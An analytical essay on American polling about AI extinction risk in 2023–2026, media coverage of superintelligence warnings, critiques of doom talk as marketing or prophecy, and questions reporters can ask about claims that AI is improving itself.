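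About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to stop them. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range.

The apparent 20-point change mostly reflects the width of the ranges people could choose from. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it.

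The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's argument from the effect of spending an evening on the subject, or from a wish to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to come, and its average before the talk was about 50 per cent, compared with 16 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though that version didn't ask them to assume that companies went unimpeded. The results therefore don't show what the public thinks. The pattern among newcomers is more interesting, because a member of Congress at a first hearing on superintelligence is in much the same position, new to the subject and listening to a confident expert. A controlled experiment on long-form argument would be more useful than another poll.

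### YouGov's question since 2023

Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines results from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2023) and YouGov (2025) with a figure from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

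| Date | Americans surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points over the twenty months after the pause letter, although the extinction statement and *Situational Awareness* both came out in that time. It was still 37 per cent in March 2025, then rose to 43 per cent by June. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the six-point rise is barely more than chance could produce. These polls give no evidence that repeated warnings steadily raise concern. In Britain, YouGov (2023), which had been asking the question for six years, found a ten-point rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, and connected it with ChatGPT and the extinction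 statement. The earlier decline in American concern suggests that such a rise may not last.

The question is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still call themselves concerned about such a terrible outcome. YouGov's second poll of April 2023 suggests that people say this readily. It asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. While 46 per cent were concerned that AI would do so, only 43 per cent had been concerned about humanity ending at all when asked earlier in the survey, without a named cause. Anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Naming a threat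 evidently makes people more likely to say that it worries them.

These problems matter less for comparisons over time, because they affect every poll in the series. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

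Both groups had heard of the same warnings and break-ins, so those events alone can't explain the gap. People often take their view of a new issue from politicians they already trust, and President Trump had dismissed talk of extinction while Bernie Sanders had promoted it. Liberals may also have come to distrust AI companies for being close to the administration. With figures for only two dates, nobody can tell whether liberals changed their minds in September or over the previous three years. A party gap did exist before the September warnings, when 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

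YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide partisan gap on the broader question of how serious AI's risks are. In its poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered them very serious.

### The polls of September 2026

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, a total of 63 per cent.

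Others described the figure in more alarming terms as they repeated it. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico as saying that 63 per cent saw "a real possibility" of destruction, which is stronger than a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented the same answers as terror. But respondents were rating the size of a risk, and a person can judge a risk to be moderate without feeling much about it. When YouGov asked about feelings that spring, 23 per cent of Americans said that advances in AI made them feel scared, and 54 per cent chose "cautious". The September news may have frightened more of them, but Politico's poll is not evidence of that. Only 37 per cent of its respondents rated the risk as more than moderate, and people without a firm opinion tend to pick the middle of a scale.

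Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone comparing the month's headline numbers could easily think that alarm was rising ten points at a time.

| Figure | Poll | What those people had said |
|---|---|---|
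| 53% | Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives |
| 63% | Politico, 13–15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

The lowest and highest figures come from the same poll, so the twenty-point gap between them can't be a change over time. The questions cover different subjects and set different thresholds for who is counted. The 73 per cent includes anyone who was at least somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival, which covers a disaster that most people live through. Politico's question was about the destruction of humanity, and respondents had to judge how likely it was.

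Comparing polls carelessly can also suggest a decline that didn't happen. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, citing a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov. The figure was 64 per cent in the poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published on 8 October. Americans had probably not become less worried, given the break-ins over the summer. YouGov draws on people who sign up to take surveys, whereas NORC recruits its panel by random selection, which could explain much of the seven-point difference.

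*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the NORC poll, which questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Majorities of both parties said too fast, though the share was higher among Democrats (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. This result is less striking than it looks, since few people would tell a pollster that human control is unimportant.

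People who say AI is developing "too fast" can also mean many things. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI would end up. Lawmakers can only guess whether people like him would support a ban on superintelligence or a jobs bill.

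### Stopping, slowing and who does the harm

The September polls agree on policy more than they first appear to. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent said AI was already good enough and development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted to continue for the benefits. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four choices, and 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Many who chose Politico's pause would probably have settled for a slowdown if offered one. Sanders could cite Politico's poll to support his bill, but the other two suggest that most voters want something milder.

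In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people take familiar dangers more seriously.

Americans mostly distrust the heads of AI companies but tend to think their warnings are sincere. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in them. In a Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. People may distrust an executive but still believe him when he says something bad about his own product.

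None of this shows that voters would choose a candidate because of AI. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a 2026 voter poll by The Argument, an American magazine, worried that only a crisis would make people care more about AI. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in the NORC poll, where 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

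### What people expect AI to be able to do

YouGov's spring survey suggests that fear of AI is not a sign that the public has accepted the idea of a singularity, though it is sometimes taken as one. The survey asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, both now and a decade from now. Each person rated 15 of the 22, chosen at random.

| Work | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
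|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within ten years would expect AI to beat people at nearly everything on this list by 2036. Only 28 per cent expected it to be better than professional scientists at research by then, barely more than the share who thought it already was. Even for medical diagnosis and driving, where people expected the most improvement, fewer than a third thought AI would do better than people. For most of these tasks, about a fifth of people were unsure, and most of the rest expected AI in 2036 to be much like AI in 2026.

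Five months later, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Some people must have changed their expectations over the summer, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. More likely, many people fear AI without expecting it to outdo them. They may be thinking of weapons, accidents or a film. A poll on extinction is therefore weak evidence of what people think about self-improving AI, which none of the questions quoted here mentions.

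### The story and the incidents behind it

Every September poll described above came after the summer's break-ins and Coxon's post. By then Dario Amodei had also called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. A respondent who told Public First that the risk was significant may have been reacting to Coxon, the break-ins, or Amodei, or may have believed it since 2023.

Polls from before September would help, but no earlier results have been published for Politico's and Quinnipiac's questions about humanity's survival. Even comparing a June poll with one from late September would show only the combined effect of the incidents and the warnings. The two are also hard to separate in principle, because the break-ins made Coxon's warning more believable and his warning gave reporters a reason to write about the break-ins again. An experiment could partly separate them by showing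 one group a plain account of the Hugging Face attack, another Coxon's post, and a third both.

Pollsters asked one question both before and after the summer. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. By late September, the figure was 53 per cent. So neither the warnings nor the incidents measurably increased people's pessimism about AI in their own lives. But someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

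The 11-point rise came well before Coxon resigned, and other surveys also found opinion turning against AI before then. In June, 71 per cent of respondents told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that people were using AI more while their views of it soured. People had become more hostile to AI mainly over matters closer to their daily lives than Coxon's warning.

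### What policymakers believe

There is little evidence about national policymakers' beliefs, and the closest thing to a systematic study covers local officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT affected public debate. By 2023, a majority of Republican officials had come to support government regulation of AI, which Democratic officials already favoured. Many officials felt poorly prepared to make decisions about AI. The dangers they expected included surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, none of which requires AI to improve itself. The two surveys can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from that of reading about it, and local officials' views in 2023 are a poor guide to what national policymakers believe in 2026.

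There is little evidence of what members of Congress believe beyond what they say in hearings, in press releases and to reporters, and they choose those words with voters and party leaders in mind. The Democrat who told a reporter that Coxon was wrong spoke anonymously, which suggests that some members hide doubts in public. Others may hide fears. Members also read polls, so a lawmaker who called for urgent action in September may have believed the warning, or may only have noticed that constituents did. An anonymous survey of members and their senior staff on how likely they think an intelligence explosion is, and when it might happen, would help to distinguish belief from a response to constituents.

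## Who gains from singularity talk, and how reporters handle it

In a Politico poll, about a quarter of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were marketing their products. Many commentators agree. Some add that talk of superintelligence makes one future look unavoidable, or that it repeats an old religious story. These criticisms are about why people make such claims and how the claims affect listeners, so they can be right even if the claims are true.

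### Fear as advertising

Almost since ChatGPT's release, critics have complained that frightening talk about AI helps to sell it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* said that "the paranoia is the marketing." Serazio (2026) made the case more fully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public. The article argues that companies that want to be worth a trillion dollars need to be selling something extremely powerful, and that few things sound more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

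*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI companies instead talk about possible dangers. This might be because, while making a cigarette deadlier doesn't improve it, an AI that can do more harm can usually also do more work.

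Serazio thinks a warning can work as an advertisement whether or not the speaker intends it, and that the danger may be real. Samrat X and Sharma (*The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, 2026) likewise thought AI's bosses might be trying to fool people about a technology that might also kill them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) goes further and calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI already does, though Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among readers in their experiments.

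Most heads of the biggest technology companies played down the fear that AI will cause human extinction, which suggests that this fear doesn't help sell AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that AGI didn't worry him at all, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said much the same. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, without Huang promoting fear of AI.

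Sam Altman's record doesn't fit the complaint well either. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and by November 2023 he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) noted that he and his peers had since turned to warning about lost jobs, which she considered the same sales pitch with a different fear. But Microsoft and Meta could pay for AI out of their profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money from outsiders, who may respond better to a dramatic story. The complaint is therefore more plausible for those two companies than for the industry as a whole.

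Warnings also invite regulation. Critics can reply that large companies like rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but that doesn't explain why a company would want Bernie Sanders to ban its main product. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed. A general slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead, but the company would also find it harder to promise investors rapid growth.

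Some people lost money or position by speaking. Jacob Coxon resigned shortly before he would have received shares in Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Their sincerity doesn't prove that their former employers are sincere. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, called the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and hypocritical. Executives who keep building AI may still believe their own warnings, even if their reason for continuing is a bad one. They may fear that a rival wouldn't stop, which is the reason Coxon gave for the companies' researchers.

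A motive for giving a warning makes it weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. An executive with shares to sell might warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, so his warning should raise the reader's estimate to only about 14 per cent. An employee who would lose money by speaking might warn of it 20 per cent of the time if it were real and 5 per cent if it weren't, so her warning should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent. The executive's warning would lower the estimate only if he were more likely to give it when the danger wasn't real.

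### Making one future look inevitable

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan criticized what he called the "manufacture of inevitability", a process that can happen whether or not anyone involved is sincere. In his account, executives say that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. Investors therefore fund it, researchers take jobs where the money is, and governments hold back from regulating companies they hope will beat foreign rivals. Other kinds of AI research lose staff and funding. The prediction then looks more plausible, partly because people acted on it.

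He also thought the story left decisions about AI to the few people who understand the technology, most of whom work for the companies, because it presents building AI safely as a technical problem with little time to solve it. His best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board, which existed to protect the public interest, said it could not rely on his candour. But staff threatened to leave, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days.

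One reply is that a forecast that comes true because people believed it has still come true. O'Sullivan's argument gives us reason to think people could have chosen otherwise, but not that superintelligence is impossible or far off. The people who warn most loudly also tend to deny that it is inevitable. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, which would make no sense if nobody could stop the technology. O'Sullivan suggests international limits on the most dangerous research and proof that a system is safe before its release, which are close to what the institute wants. His complaint applies much better to politicians such as JD Vance, who doubted that America could pause when China might not.

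Researchers who study these shared pictures of the future call them "sociotechnical imaginaries". The term comes from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who defined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The institutional part matters most here, because a vision starts to guide policy once budgets, agencies and laws depend on it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three such visions by reading one manifesto for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity, and wants an international halt or very strict limits. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem if governments keep out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, wants communities harmed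 by technology to shape it and be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that each vision leaves its believers only a narrow range of policies to consider.

That conclusion is plausible, but manifestos are written with unusual certainty, and one per group is a small sample. The study also didn't test whether any government had adopted these views. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe an earlier comparison of official AI strategies, published in 2022, that comes closer to doing so. It found that China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, so governments were writing this way before ChatGPT brought the singularity into the headlines. It also described a "lock-in" effect, in which governments that have spent money and made promises feel they must keep going. This effect could apply to a data-centre programme as much as to a plan for superintelligence.

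### The likeness to religious prophecy

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) likened the story of AI doom to religious stories about the end of the world. Both have six stages: a flawed present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue, and a paradise. In the AI version, the suffering is mass unemployment and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to control the machine. Thelot inferred that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties.

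The inference doesn't follow, because the pattern fits both true and false warnings. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Climate change also fits the six stages easily, from a polluted present to a clean economy, but that doesn't show whether the planet is warming.

The match is also looser than it looks, because Thelot took the stages from different people, and few people believe in all of them. Ray Kurzweil promises paradise and escape from the body, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects everybody to die and promises nothing afterwards.

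Thelot's better argument is a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, gives an example from 1014, when the Archbishop of York told the English that the world was nearing its end. This record is a good reason to distrust people who offer a date and no explanation. It is weaker evidence against extinction, since nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Most of the failed prophets also relied on scripture, whereas a claim about AI depends on what machines can do, which people can test.

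The singularity story's likeness to religion may help explain why it spreads so easily among people who have never read I. J. Good. Thelot also asked who would be saved, meaning who would share in the wealth that advanced AI might bring. That question needs an answer even if the comparison with religion is wrong.

### The complaint against the sceptics

Other writers thought the press had been too dismissive of AI. In February 2026, *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* in The Irish Times complained of "incurious scepticism" among cultural commentators, who had used AI to express justified worries about capitalism and power without learning much about the technology. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, identified three forms of denial in leading outlets: the claims that AI is incompetent, that it merely repeats patterns in text, and that it will have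 little effect on the economy.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, wrote that every existing AI system "undoubtedly" belonged to the kind built for a single area of work, and put large language models in the same category as Go programs. By then, a single language model could translate, write software and explain a medical result. The LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* described AI agents as linked language models that often amplify errors instead of catching them. Agents made many errors in 2026, but they also did much of the coding at leading laboratories.

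Mounk was right about the first two forms of denial. How a model produces a proof matters little to a mathematician who was trying to prove the same theorem. It is still unclear whether he was right about the third, because better models have not yet transformed most businesses. He also overstated his case when he wrote that AI rivalled all but the most gifted people in most fields.

It is harder to establish whether the sceptics left readers unprepared. In the spring of 2026 only a minority of Americans expected AI to overtake professional scientists within ten years, and that autumn AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. These low expectations are consistent with the complaint, but nobody has tested whether sceptical articles caused them. The sceptics could also still be right about extinction, even though they were wrong about what AI could do.

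Press attention was a poor guide to AI progress. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, remarked that people had simply moved on from the subject. AI was improving quickly at the time, and six months later extinction was back in the headlines.

### Sources, pairs and frames

In September most reporters relied on people who worked in the industry or had just left it. Ball wrote in the magazine Prospect, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that these reporters had assumed the people making AI must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the interviewer replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Samrat X and Sharma quote Hinton as also telling the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". An interviewer could have asked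 why he then found this estimate reasonable.

Ball has also argued, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This goes too far, since company leaders recently predicted the pace of AI progress better than independent superforecasters did. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus more usefully argued that Coxon, who had worked at two laboratories, was a good witness to what people there believed but had no special knowledge of whether humanity would survive until 2030. Marcus thought the media too rarely made this distinction.

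Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recommends that reporters also report who funds a warning. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, but few articles about its letters mention this. The same scrutiny should apply to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI. News outlets have an interest too. A *Guardian* journalist said in 2023 that an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases.

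Many outlets try to be fair by pairing a believer with a sceptic. On 15 September, the news site Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares arguing that the threat was real. The next day it published *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, in which the technology critic Paris Marx argued that such stories impress investors and that the greater threat was environmental. Both could be right, so a reader could finish both essays without learning how likely a disaster is. The pairing also left out people who expect fast progress without an intelligence explosion. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

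*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) helps explain why such debates remain unresolved. The researchers analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and others in 2023. They found three recurring disputes: whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge as systems grow, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

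Reporters usually present the third dispute, but people often disagree about it because they disagree about the other two. If a model writes code for its successor, someone who sees AI as a tool will say that a company has improved its product, while someone who sees it as a mind will say that the AI is reproducing. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on familiar frames. Their study was meant to build a theory and didn't test how any frame affects readers.

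### Forecasts that nobody scores

In September 2026, Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk kept making nearly the same forecast with a later date. The table adds Musk's remarks at Davos and another remark that Jin (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| When Musk spoke | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
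| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026, and the end of 2027 at the latest |
| 31 August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | The end of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Surpass people in every field | The end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Each forecast puts the event about one to two years away. Marcus is right that the first one failed, but the later ones make a somewhat different claim, since being superhuman at everything digital is a higher standard than being smarter than any one person. All three forecasts from 2026 mention the end of 2027, so readers will soon be able to check that prediction.

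Marcus blamed the press for repeating such claims without checking the speaker's record, as he said *The Information* had just done with Musk's forecasts about robots. He made the same complaint about an interview in *TIME*, in which Altman said he had not expected a year earlier to be on a short path to superintelligence. Altman had written in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", an obvious point for the interviewer to raise. As exceptions, Marcus named Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, who had challenged Musk, and Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker*, who had challenged Altman.

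Reporters can check forecasts against outcomes without much difficulty. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous project, lists eleven prominent forecasts. Five had come due by September, and only one of them, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Five forecasts are too few to judge an industry, and a hit-or-miss grade doesn't show how late a forecast was. The ledger counts Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 as a miss. But according to Daniel Kokotajlo, AI wrote almost all the code at companies like Amodei's by September 2026, so the forecast was less than a year out for the leading laboratories. Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 is also a miss, and it is five years overdue. Reporters would learn much more about whom to believe if they recorded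 how late each forecast was.

### What readers in different places hear

Even careful readers may hear about different dangers depending on where they live and which outlets they read. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the harms each article described and sort them into standard categories.

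Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common AI risks covered overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets covered them much less than the others. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also concentrated on these harms, while right-leaning ones wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI. Both used politicised language. Two members of Congress who say they are worried about AI risk may therefore have read about quite different risks, neither of which requires AI to improve itself.

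The researchers could download only about 18 per cent of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so the sample underrepresents newspapers that charge readers. It also ends before the break-ins and warnings of 2026, which may have made coverage more uniform.

### Questions for a claim that AI is "improving itself"

Headlines often leave out the definition needed to check a claim, as several did with Altman's remark about the singularity. A reporter can recover it by asking a few questions. In the invented example that follows, a company announces that its new model "is improving itself" and has written 90 per cent of the code for its successor.

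| Question | The company's answer | What the reporter can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI change? | Code and training data for the next model, but not its own weights | The AI is helping to build a successor |
| What did people still do? | They chose the experiments and judged the results | The loop is only partly automatic |
| How much faster is the research? | Coding was 40 per cent of the work and now goes ten times as fast | Research as a whole is about 1.6 times as fast |
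| Is each round shorter than the last? | The last three models took seven, six and six months | There is no clear sign of an explosion |
| What else changed? | The company doubled its supply of chips | AI may not explain all of the speed-up |
| Who has checked this? | Nobody outside the company | The figures need an outside review |

The third answer is that the research becomes about 1.6 times as fast. The 60 per cent of the work that isn't coding takes as long as before, and the coding shrinks from 40 per cent of the old total to 4, so the same research takes 64 per cent of the time it used to. That is a large gain, but much smaller than "90 per cent of the code" suggests.

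The reporter should also ask what the company is selling. Readers should know if it plans to offer shares next month, though the plan doesn't change the other answers. An accurate headline would be "Company says AI has made its research about 1.6 times as fast."

Finally, reporters can ask the company for a forecast with a date. If the company expects its next model in five months, the reporter can check back then. A model that arrives on time, without extra chips or staff, would be some evidence that development rounds are getting shorter. If it takes seven months, the company should have to explain the delay.
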